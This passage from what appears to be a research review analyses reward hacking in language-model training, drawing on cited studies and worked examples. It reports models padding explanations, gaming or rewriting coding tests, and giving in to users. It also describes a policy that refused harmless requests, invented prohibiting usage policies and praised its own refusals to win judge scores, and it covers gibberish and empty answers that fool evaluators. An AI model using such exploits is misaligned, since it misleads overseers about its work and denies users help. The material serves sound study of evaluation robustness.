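| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0, 0 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
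| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 0.46, 0.56 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall-only | 0.692 | 0.47 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Random flips, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | −0.15, −0.16 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Random flips, 30% | 0.641 | −0.20 | 5.1 to 4.5 |
| Outcome-only | 0.714 | 0.23 | 6.2 to 4.6 |

The gap between proxy and true score distinguishes random from systematic error here, but the final true score does not. The model trained with 30% random flips ended at a true score of 0.641, and one of the models trained on the sufficiency evaluator ended at 0.639. The sufficiency evaluator overstated quality, while the noisy evaluator understated it. The noisy evaluator did so because random flips lowered the scores of good explanations more often than they raised the scores of bad ones, so it may not understate quality on other tasks.

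The citation counts show more specifically that the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features when trained with the sufficiency and recall-only evaluators. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, for a true score of 0.55, but the sufficiency evaluator gave it the maximum score. The explanations did not get longer in words, so monitoring word count would not have detected the padding.

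The sufficiency runs reinforced one specific flaw, yet the gap between proxy and true score widened gradually from the first steps. Since the prompt did not describe the scoring, the simplest explanation for the padding is a habit that training reinforced a little at a time, though the curves cannot confirm this.

Random error drove the true score below its starting level, which independent error cannot do if optimization only reweights the starting model's outputs. The flips may not be independent of quality, and noisy training steps may also have damaged the model. With an earlier optimizer that did not limit the size of updates, the run with 15% flips collapsed to a true score of 0.083. Even the run with the exact evaluator collapsed on one seed, to 0.401. The true score can therefore fall even when the proxy is accurate, so researchers need to track the proxy score as well.

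The outcome-only run shows that a large gap can appear with almost no optimization. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so all eight outputs in a group usually got the same score. With no difference in scores to learn from, the algorithm made no update on 137 of 150 steps. The gap of 0.23 arose mostly because the evaluator measured so little.

After these runs, Arunkumar and colleagues estimated each evaluator's selection error on the training tasks, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. It was 0.19 for the 15% flips and 0.21 for the sufficiency evaluator, and the two did similar damage relative to training on exact scores. But the sufficiency runs made updates on only 55% to 66% of their steps, compared with 100% for random flips. After adjusting for this, evaluators that overstated quality did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection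 error as those that understated it. A second implementation reproduced the direction of this difference but not the size of the damage. The sufficiency evaluator lowered the true score by 0.22 in the original runs and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten replications, and none of the causes the team tested accounted for the discrepancy.

An exploit can also go undetected in the true score. One of the sufficiency-trained models still cited nearly everything when tested on five real access policies, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Citing everything happens to score well under the formula on those policies, and this padding model got the highest average true score of the six models compared, though the differences were within the margin of error.

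### Policy size and capability

If larger models were better at finding a proxy's flaws, their gold scores should peak earlier or the gap between their proxy and gold scores should be wider. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimizing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap was almost the same. Reinforcement learning against a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave a similar result.

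This is what we would expect from incidental exploitation if the gap depends mainly on the proxy's errors. But two model sizes are weak evidence, and neither model was capable by current standards. Gao and colleagues assumed, without testing this, that their models were too weak for adversarial strategies. They added that adversarial effects might come with a phase change that breaks their fitted laws. The proxies also learned from the gold model's labels and shared its architecture, so some outputs could fool both models, and the experiment would miss these exploits because they leave no gap.

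Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied a varied set of reinforcement learning environments and, as Gao and colleagues note, found phase transitions in some of them, where behaviour changes suddenly as agents become more capable. Greater capability can cause such a jump even if the agent has no representation of the evaluator. An agent that cannot carry out an exploit never earns the reward for it, but a slightly more capable agent may sometimes succeed, and the reward can then reinforce the behaviour.

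Arunkumar and colleagues varied competence by changing how much supervised training a model got before reinforcement learning. With less supervised training, the small model Phi-3.5-mini had a true score 0.017 lower (standard error 0.039) when trained with the sufficiency evaluator than when trained on exact scores. With more supervised training, the gap was 0.087 (standard error 0.031). The team had predicted this change and concludes that competence determines whether the hack does damage.

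Three results weaken this evidence. The two losses differ by 0.070, only about 1.4 times the combined standard error. The less competent model also cited about one feature more than its control did, so it may already have been padding without lowering its true score much. A further prediction, that damage would keep growing with competence, failed.

### Abrupt breaks

Adversarial effects might arrive suddenly, so an abrupt break in the true-score curve could suggest that the model has started to target its evaluator. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides curves for testing this idea. The paper's main contribution is a detector that withholds reward from suspected exploits, but it also tracks three exploits under ordinary reinforcement learning.

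| Exploit | Before and after training | Gold evaluator | Step at which the gold score diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to users who disagree with a correct answer | 36.2% to 72.4% of cases | GPT-4's rating of factual accuracy | About 4,000 |
| Padding summaries | 148 to 347 tokens on average | Word overlap with a reference summary | About 3,500 |
| Gaming visible coding tests | 4.2% to 61.3% of solutions | Success on hidden tests | About 1,000 |

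The gold score peaked and began to decline earliest in code gaming, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to the model quickly learning to game the tests. Success on hidden tests was still higher after training (34.2%) than before it (28.5%). The model may have improved on the problems it did not game. Comparisons between the three curves need care because each uses a different gold evaluator.

The breaks also do not line up with the spread of the exploits, so a break in the average score is a poor guide to when an exploit takes hold. Beigi and colleagues report that all three behaviours stayed near their starting levels until about step 1,500 and then began to increase together. The gold score for coding therefore diverged about 500 steps before gaming began to increase, and the gold score for factual accuracy diverged 2,500 steps after sycophancy began to increase.

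Ordinary reinforcement can also make a rare exploit seem to appear suddenly. Suppose the share of a model's outputs that use the exploit, q, starts at one in 10,000, and each training step multiplies the odds, q/(1 − q), by 1.1. Odds grow by a constant factor when an algorithm reweights outputs by an exponential of their reward and the exploit keeps the same advantage. Suppose also that outputs with the exploit have a true score of 0, while the true score of all other outputs rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.65 over 150 steps.

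| Training step | Share of outputs with the exploit | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.1% | 0.52 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.54 |
| 75 | 11% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 58% | 0.25 |
| 125 | 94% | 0.04 |

For the first 50 steps, the curve looks like healthy training. The true score then falls by half between steps 75 and 100, although the reinforcement is no stronger than it was at the start. The calculation does not require the model to represent its evaluator.

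Real training can be more abrupt than this. In a simple policy-gradient method with two options, the expected update to the log-odds of the exploit is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the exploit. An exploit used in one output in 10,000 therefore gets about 1/2,500 of the update it would get at 50%. The algorithm also cannot reinforce an exploit it has not sampled, and with 128 outputs in each batch, an exploit that rare takes 78 batches on average to appear.

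The code-gaming results fit this explanation, though they don't rule out targeting. Gaming rose from 4.2% of solutions to about 59% between steps 1,500 and 4,000, so its odds increased about 33-fold. An average increase in the odds of 0.14% per step, compounded, is enough to produce that. The starting model apparently gamed some tests already, in which case training only had to make an existing behaviour more common. However, GPT-4 classified the solutions and may have misclassified some of the initial 4.2%.

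The gap between proxy and true score can also widen at different speeds because exploits differ in how much proxy reward they earn and how much each use lowers the true score. Code that games its visible tests can earn full proxy reward and fail every hidden test, while adding a few sentences to an answer changes either score only slightly. A gap that widens gradually can still come from targeted exploitation, because a model could represent its raters as people who like agreement and become a little more agreeable with each update.

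The share of outputs that use a particular exploit is more informative than the average true score. If reinforcement of constant strength is spreading the exploit, the log-odds of that share should rise in a fairly straight line over training steps. A sharp jump above that line would need another explanation, particularly if the exploit had not yet earned any reward. Targeted exploitation could explain the jump, but so could an unusually large update or a change in the mix of training tasks.

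## Rescoring a trained model's outputs with a different evaluator

Rescoring tests whether a model's high scores depend on the evaluator that supplied its reward. Researchers train a model against evaluator A, then score the same set of its outputs with A and with evaluators that differ from A in known ways. If A rates the outputs much higher than the others do, training has probably favoured outputs that A overrates.

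### The surviving fraction

The experiment needs two sets of outputs for the same prompts, one from the model before training and one from the model after it. Researchers score both sets with A and with other evaluators, B and C. B might be a copy of A trained with a different random seed, which changes some of its initial weights and the order of its training data. C might have different training data, belong to another model family, or be another kind of evaluator, such as a language-model judge in place of a reward model. Evaluators use different scales, so it helps to express each score in standard deviations of that evaluator's scores for the starting model. The surviving fraction under C is then

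(C's score after training − C's score before) / (A's score after training − A's score before)

The table gives an invented example. Its last two columns show the results of the same test on best-of-27 sampling from the starting model, which also gains about 2.0 under A if the scores are normally distributed.

| Evaluator | Trained model's gain | Surviving fraction | Best-of-27 gain | Surviving fraction |
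|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 | 100% |
| B (different seed) | 1.7 | 85% | 1.8 | 90% |
| C (different family and data) | 0.5 | 25% | 1.4 | 70% |

Rescoring with C removes 30% of the gain from selecting among the starting model's ordinary outputs, so a loss of that size would not suggest an exploit. It removes 75% of the trained model's gain, which means training has shifted the model toward outputs that A overrates much more than C does.

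The best-of-n comparison also guards against a misleading result when C is noisy. Suppose A measured the true objective perfectly, and C equalled the true value plus independent error of the same variance. Any real improvement, measured in each evaluator's own standard deviations, would be only 71% as large on C as on A. Noise in C shrinks the gains of the trained model and the best-of-n outputs alike, so it can't explain why one keeps much more of its gain than the other.

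An average doesn't show how the loss is distributed across outputs. If 25% of the gain survives rescoring, every output could have kept a quarter of its gain, or a quarter of the outputs could have kept all of theirs and the rest none. One would expect the second pattern from a specific exploit, particularly if the outputs that lost their gains share a feature.

### How different the second evaluator is

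Bai and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this experiment. They trained two reward models on separate parts of a human preference dataset, then used one to train a policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, suspected that this gap understated the problem, because both reward models were built from base models with the same pretraining data (the general text a model learns from before specialized training).

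Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They turned each one into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

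The reward models agreed less about the outputs that selection favoured. When one of the largest picked the best of 64 summaries, its score rose by 2.21 points over a single draw. Reward models that shared its pretraining showed about 89% of that gain, and those with a different pretraining seed showed about 76%. Larger reward models did not agree more closely. Across different pretraining seeds, the figure was about 80% for the smallest models, which had 220 million parameters, and 76% for those with 3 billion.

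The surviving fractions barely changed between best-of-2 and best-of-64. This is expected when the two evaluators' scores are jointly normal, because the expected score under one is then a linear function of the score under the other. A fixed loss of about a quarter is therefore a reasonable baseline for incidental exploitation with these reward models. A surviving fraction that fell steadily with more optimization would need further explanation.

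The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Some of this decline could occur without any exploit. If training makes a policy's outputs more alike in quality, the reward models have smaller real differences on which to base their rankings.

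The second evaluator's training data also matter, because an evaluator trained on the same data as A can share A's errors and overstate how much of the gain is real. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. PaLM 2's ratings revealed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

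### Averaging several evaluators

If evaluators make different mistakes, averaging their scores should leave less for a policy to exploit. An average of several reward models is called an ensemble. To see how much an ensemble can help, suppose each evaluator's score is the sum of the true value (variance 1), an error that all the evaluators share (variance 1), and an error of its own (variance 4). If these are all independent and normal, selecting the best of 100 outputs gives the following averages.

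| Evaluators averaged | Error variance | Average score of the selected output | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.14 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 4.20 | 1.50 |
| Very many | 1.0 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Averaging five evaluators cuts the variance of their individual errors from 4 to 0.8 but does not reduce the error they share. Even a very large ensemble therefore overstates the selected output's value by a factor of two. Rescoring has the same limitation. In this example, a second evaluator's score would rise by a third as much as A's, but only a sixth of A's gain was real.

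Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models that differed only in random seed. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest of the five scores, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement (half the variance of the scores, in the main best-of-n results).

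When the training labels were accurate, the gold score did not fall under any of the three methods, even with best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 outputs. Coste and colleagues then reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Averaging the scores now led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement still prevented it. Averaging may have failed because all five reward models had learned from the same wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

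Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. Ensembles helped, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds. In best-of-64 summarization with the largest reward models, the selected summaries beat summaries from the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members had different ones. But reinforcement learning could still make the outputs worse. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score the larger reward model gave the outputs by 1.33 points when training used a single reward model, and by 0.47 when it used the average of five reward models with different pretraining seeds.

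They also found exploits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. When they trained a chat assistant for helpfulness, about half its answers became lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, among both those raters preferred and those they rejected. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post, although human raters had only slightly favoured length and copying. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could contradict the source.

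Part of the explanation is that an ensemble's members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy into those regions. Coste and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, would also have missed any flaw that the gold model shared with the reward models it trained. Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM*, a 2025 paper on combining specialized reward models, lists versions that give several outputs to one shared network or average the weights of separately trained models. It also notes that a single reward model can keep its systematic biases. Judging by the evidence from different pretraining seeds, reward models that share most of their weights probably share more of their errors too.

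### Exploits that survive a change of judge

Language-model judges can write out their reasoning before they give a score, which might make them harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this helps when the judge supplies the reward. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a wide range of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges on those scores, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

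The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores (distillation), then went through reinforcement learning to predict the scores more accurately. Liu and colleagues used each judge to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then used the gold judge to score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

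Most policies trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually received the maximum score of 9 from that judge, while their gold scores peaked and then fell steeply. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty at any of the four strengths tested. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The surviving fraction alone would suggest that reasoning had solved the problem.

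Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 outputs from the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and found the same strategy in all of them. The model refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that prohibited it, and praised its own refusal. It did this, for example, when asked for an essay on good habits. The gold judge's instructions already required very low scores for answers crafted to win high ones. Liu and colleagues then rewrote the instructions to target this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

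The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the policy won about 90% of comparisons in creative writing, placing it above Gemini 2.5 and close to o3, a much stronger reasoning model. Unlike the training judge, GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time, and the requests came from a different source. However, both judges are OpenAI models, so other language models may not share a flaw that these two have in common.

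The exploit transferred less well to the benchmark's harder technical questions, where the same policy scored 39.1%, below the baseline's 50%. The policies that started from Qwen models also scored lower on Arena-Hard-V2, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in starting model. They also trained a Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. That policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions. Its answers added requirements that the user had never stated and that the answers themselves met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine, which put the competing answer at a disadvantage.

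The table shows how well several of the judges agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers, and what happened when each was used to train a policy. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, multiplied by 100.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the resulting policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Peaked, then fell |
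| Non-reasoning, 14B, with the gold judge's scoring guidelines | 89.7 | Peaked, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, without distillation | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, with distillation | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, with distillation | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A training judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict whether gains would hold up under the gold judge. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet only training against the reasoning judge produced policies that the gold judge rated highly.

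Distillation seems to have been essential. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes a judge more effective, and that detailed supervision may matter more than final scores. Another possible explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so a policy that learns to exploit one learns to exploit the other. Gold scores fell more severely with judges distilled from short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, than with judges that averaged about 200. They were highest on average with judges that used nearly 1,000 tokens. Longer reasoning might make a small judge better at judging, or it might make the judge copy the gold judge more closely, including its flaws.

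### Flaws that some evaluators share and others lack

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from a failed training run. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received each question with its correct answer and decided whether the policy's response matched. The policy collapsed into responses of fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then gave other judges ten responses with no real content, such as punctuation marks and generic opening phrases.

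On a set of questions from many subjects, LLaMA3-70B accepted these responses 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. If researchers had rescored the same outputs from the collapsed policy, much of the gain would probably have remained with LLaMA3-70B as the evaluator, and nearly all of it would probably have disappeared with Claude 4.

Model family did not reliably predict which judges shared the flaw. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 9% of the empty responses, far fewer than its larger relative. Averages over several triggers could also mislead. One specialized judge accepted 4.6% of the empty responses on the mixed-subject questions, but accepted a blank response to 66.8% of the questions in a mathematics dataset. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have different rates.

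Zhao and colleagues also found that letting a judge reason first, or taking a majority vote over its repeated judgements, did not reliably help and sometimes made matters worse. Repeated voting averages out a judge's random variation but not its systematic flaws, much as in the ensemble example.

Other flaws are peculiar to a single evaluator. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find outputs that one reward model overrated and a second one did not. In their controlled experiment, the two reward models differed only in random seed. For every test prompt, the search found a response that the first reward model scored above the starting model's average but a gold reward model scored near the bottom of the starting model's range. Ordinary reinforcement learning, run for three times the optimal number of steps, produced such responses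 for only 1.3% of prompts. Searching for disagreement therefore easily found severe flaws peculiar to one seed, but ordinary training seldom ended up exploiting them.

Disagreement between the two reward models predicted low gold scores only among the extreme responses found by the search, where its correlation with the gold score was −0.70. Among the starting model's ordinary responses, the correlation was −0.05. The −0.70 is partly a result of how Bukharin and colleagues set up the search, which rewarded responses for scoring badly with the second reward model. Such a search will also miss any flaw that both reward models share.

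Even when many evaluators seem to share a flaw, the exploits may differ for each one. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that reward models score highly. They attacked two reward models from the same series, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. On average, the Llama-based model scored reference answers from GPT-5 at 17.5, random gibberish at −3.4, and gibberish from the two versions of the search at 33.6 and 43.8. The Qwen-based model showed the same pattern, with averages of 8.1 for the reference answers, −7.9 for random gibberish, and 16.9 and 14.8 for gibberish from the searches.

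Both reward models can therefore be exploited with gibberish, though neither overrates gibberish in general. Zhang and colleagues searched against each model separately and did not report whether text that raised one model's score also raised the other's. Some of the flaws may be very specific. In one attack on the Llama-based model, cutting the text from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered its average score from above 30 to about 7. If a policy learned to produce text like this, the policy's gain in score might vanish under even a slightly different evaluator.

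### What a surviving or vanishing gain can show

When a gain is not a real improvement, the fraction of it that remains under the second evaluator measures how far the two evaluators share the flaw that produced it. This fraction does not show whether the policy represents its evaluator, because any result could occur either way.

| Result of rescoring | The policy does not represent its evaluator | The policy represents its evaluator |
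|---|---|---|
| The gain vanishes | Selection or training fitted errors peculiar to A | The policy aims at a flaw that only A has |
| The gain survives | Selection or training favoured a general bias, such as a preference for length | The policy aims at a weakness that many evaluators have |

A gain that vanishes under rescoring does not show that the policy targeted evaluator A, because outputs can come to fit A closely through score feedback alone. The gibberish searches received only scores, and they still found text closely fitted to a particular reward model. A policy that had read A's source code and chosen to exploit a bug in it would produce the same result.

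A gain that survives rescoring is equally ambiguous. The drift towards lists and longer summaries looks like a general bias that training amplified. Liu and colleagues found outputs that are harder to interpret because they contain text that seems to address a judge. This text makes targeted exploitation more plausible, but training could also have reinforced self-praise that first appeared by chance. That explanation would fit the late, rapid rise in the gold score. A gain can also survive because the outputs are better, so someone has to read them or check them against the true objective.

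Rescoring is more informative when the second evaluator lacks one known flaw and is otherwise as similar to A as possible. Zhao and colleagues came close to this with a variant of an existing judge. Other researchers had made the older judge by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues trained the same starting model on those examples plus 20,000 truncated answers labelled as wrong. The new judge accepted almost none of the empty responses and agreed with human judgements about as well as the best judges they tested (Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.90). If a policy's gain vanished when researchers replaced the older judge with the new one, empty or truncated answers would be the likely cause. If the gain survived, it must have come from something else.

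## Patching the evaluator and continuing training

Researchers can correct the evaluator and continue training to see how quickly the model stops using an exploit and which exploit, if any, it uses next. Rescoring can't show this because it leaves the model's outputs fixed.

A careful version of this experiment copies one checkpoint (a saved state of the model partway through training) into several branches and gives each branch a different evaluator. Suppose the record-sorting tests have two flaws. They do not count the records, and they check the order of only the first hundred. Researchers fix the first flaw in one branch, the second in another, and both in a third, and they keep the original tests in a fourth. They then track the share of outputs in each branch that exploit each flaw. The branches start from the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the evaluators or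 from chance.

The starting rates matter as much as the final ones. If programs that sort only the first hundred records go from 5% of outputs to 60% after researchers patch the counting flaw, the model has clearly moved to the remaining flaw, but a rise from 50% to 60% would show little. It also matters whether this second exploit had earned any reward before the patch.

### One coding model in seven branches

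Beigi and colleagues used this design in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, on about 3,200 programming-contest problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known flaws. These flaws let a program make every comparison with the right answer succeed, end the tests early, or interfere with the test configuration. The model saw the problem statements but not the tests or any list of flaws. A complete test suite served as the gold evaluator.

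The share of gold tests passed peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later fell to 0.12, while the share of proxy tests passed climbed to 0.86. Beigi and colleagues define sustained onset as the first checkpoint where the hack rate is at least 0.25 for two evaluations in a row, which happened at about step 164. At about step 180, with the hack rate at 0.40 and still rising, they copied the model into branches. They did not tell the model that the reward had changed.

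They also measured whether the model could explain the flaws. At each checkpoint they showed it programs from a fixed set that passed the proxy and failed the gold tests. They asked whether the program solved the task, whether a limited proxy evaluator would accept it, and whether there was a concrete mechanism that would let it pass despite failing the task. Two language-model judges scored each answer from 0 to 5. If C, P and E are the scores on the three questions, the direct-probe score is

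Φ = the share of programs for which C ≥ 4, P ≥ 4 and E ≥ 4

The score at the branching point was 0.74, which means the model gave strong answers to all three questions for 74% of the programs.

| Reward from step 180 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Original flawed tests | Hack rate rose towards about 0.65; direct-probe score ended at 0.78 |
| Two flaws closed, one open (three branches) | After 60 steps, between 49% and 61% of outputs exploited the open flaw |
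| All three flaws closed | Direct-probe score ended at 0.73 |
| Gold tests | Hack rate fell to 0.06 within 20 steps and later to 0.03; direct-probe score ended at 0.71 |
| Random numbers between 0 and 1 | Hack rate fell to between 0.04 and 0.07; direct-probe score fell to about 0.15 |
| Gold tests for 80 steps, then the flawed tests again | Hack rate rose from 0.03 to 0.25 in 22 steps |

In the three branches with one open flaw, exploits of that flaw made up 85% to 91% of all hacks. The remaining 9% to 15% are puzzling, because a program counts as a hack only if it passes the proxy, and the other known flaws had been patched. Either the patches were incomplete, the model had found exploits outside the three known families, or the count used the original tests. The model's answers about the open flaw improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of that flaw increased.

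Beigi and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a more adaptable ability than a set of memorized exploits, and that gold reward suppressed its use of that ability without removing it. They think the direct-probe score stayed near 0.73 under gold reward because the model retained what it had learned about the flaws, which would explain why hacking returned in 22 steps after originally taking 164. The results come from one preprint on one kind of task, with three flaws that the experimenters already knew about.

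The direct-probe score is also weaker evidence of targeting than it may seem. The questions mention a limited evaluator, so a high score shows that the model can explain a flaw when pointed towards one, not that it represents the evaluator while writing its own programs. The scoring guide for the first question rewards a clear, reasoned verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. A model that is better at explaining flaws also does not necessarily exploit them more often. Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained in the same way, had a higher direct-probe score than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.82 against 0.78) but a lower hack rate (0.48 against 0.65).

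### How much retained habits can explain

All three flaws in the tests had been open for 180 steps before the branches split, so the model could have learned to exploit each of them. Once two are patched, programs that exploit the third earn more reward than most others, so the algorithm reinforces them even if the model doesn't represent the tests.

The speeds fit this explanation. Between steps 164 and 180, the odds of a hack doubled from 1:3 to 2:3, rising about 4.4% per step. At that pace, an exploit used in 7% of outputs at the branching point would reach about 50% in 60 steps. Hacks made up 40% of outputs at step 180, so at least two of the three exploit families must have started at 20% or less. In those branches, the open flaw's share more than doubled, but this shift was no faster than the one the original training had already produced.

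The contrast between 22 steps and 164 overstates the difference in speed because the two counts start from different hacking rates. The original model began with almost no hacks, while the gold-trained model still hacked 3% of the time. It is fairer to compare the 22 steps with the time the original run took to climb from a similar level to 0.25. Beigi and colleagues write that hacking rose over the final sixty steps. If that run ended near step 200, the last checkpoint they discuss, the rise began near step 140 and took roughly 25 steps to reach 0.25, so the gold-trained model's rebound was hardly faster.

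Gold training may have left those 3% because such rare exploits provided little training signal. It cut the odds of a hack about tenfold in the first 20 steps but only about twofold over the next 60. The rebound could then have started from the remaining hacks.

Hacking can also fade and return when nobody changes the evaluator. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. For about ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in many outputs but kept checks that their own programs could not pass. They then mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that nothing could fail. The pattern recurred with five random seeds for each model.

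Wu and Tang concluded that the models returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini, one of the two models, kept finding honest solutions and never returned to hacking. When they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner, and with a tighter limit they returned even earlier. A patching experiment therefore needs a branch that keeps the original evaluator, and the tasks should be equally hard in every branch. Otherwise, a return to hacking that would have happened without the patch could look like a response to it.

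Some of Beigi and colleagues' results suggest more than a habit. Most directly, hacking fell by 26 percentage points when they removed the model's internal activity linked to the three probe questions. The direct-probe score also helped predict later hacking. Among checkpoints from before sustained onset with hack rates below 5%, those with low scores had an average hack rate of 5% twenty steps later, while those with high scores averaged 37%. But "below 5%" covers both a model that hacks one time in a thousand and one that hacks one time in 25, and the second would reach 37% much sooner under ordinary reinforcement.

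The 12-to-17-step lead is open to a similar doubt. Suppose reinforcement raises both the odds of explaining an exploit and the odds of using it by 5% per step, and the odds of explaining it start out twice as high. The odds of explaining it will then reach any given level about 14 steps before the odds of using it do, even though neither causes the other.

The random-reward result is harder to interpret. Random reward favours no behaviour on average, yet hacking fell nearly as far as it did under gold reward. Noisy updates may have degraded what the model had recently learned, or a KL penalty, if training included one, may have pulled the model back towards its starting point. Either could also lower the direct-probe score. If the model's ordinary coding skill declined in the same branch, the lower score would be weak evidence about the evaluator in particular.

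### Controls that would separate the explanations

Beigi and colleagues did not retrain the random-reward branch on the flawed tests, but doing so would be a good experiment. That branch ended with about as many hacks as the gold branch but a far lower direct-probe score. Hacking should return much more slowly in the random-reward branch than in the gold branch if the ability to explain the flaws drives relearning, and at least as fast if only the remaining frequency of the exploits matters.

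A second missing control is a model that learned the exploits by imitation. Researchers could finetune the original model on programs containing the exploits, without reasoning or reward, until it hacked 3% of the time, and then train it on the flawed tests. If its hacking rate rose to 25% in about 22 steps, that would show that copying the exploits is enough to produce the rebound.

The nearest existing experiment is in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equalled a target, but they could also edit the files that stated the problem and checked the answer. The proxy was whether the check passed, and the true score was whether the expression solved the original problem. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack.

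Khalifa and colleagues then finetuned models on all 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the check. About 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, were hacks. The finetuned models still almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began. Several that had previously stayed honest began hacking within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hack rate of 96%. When the team removed the hacks from the finetuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning with that model, hacking stayed near zero.

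So an exploit can be too rare to show up in a model's hack rate and still determine the result of later training. The demonstrations also seem to have affected which exploit the model used. Nearly all of the finetuned Qwen2.5-7B model's hacks disabled the check, which o4-mini had sometimes done, while a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone always changed the problem instead. The two models differ in size, so imitation may not fully explain the difference. Susceptibility also varied widely between models, and Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to hack even after finetuning.

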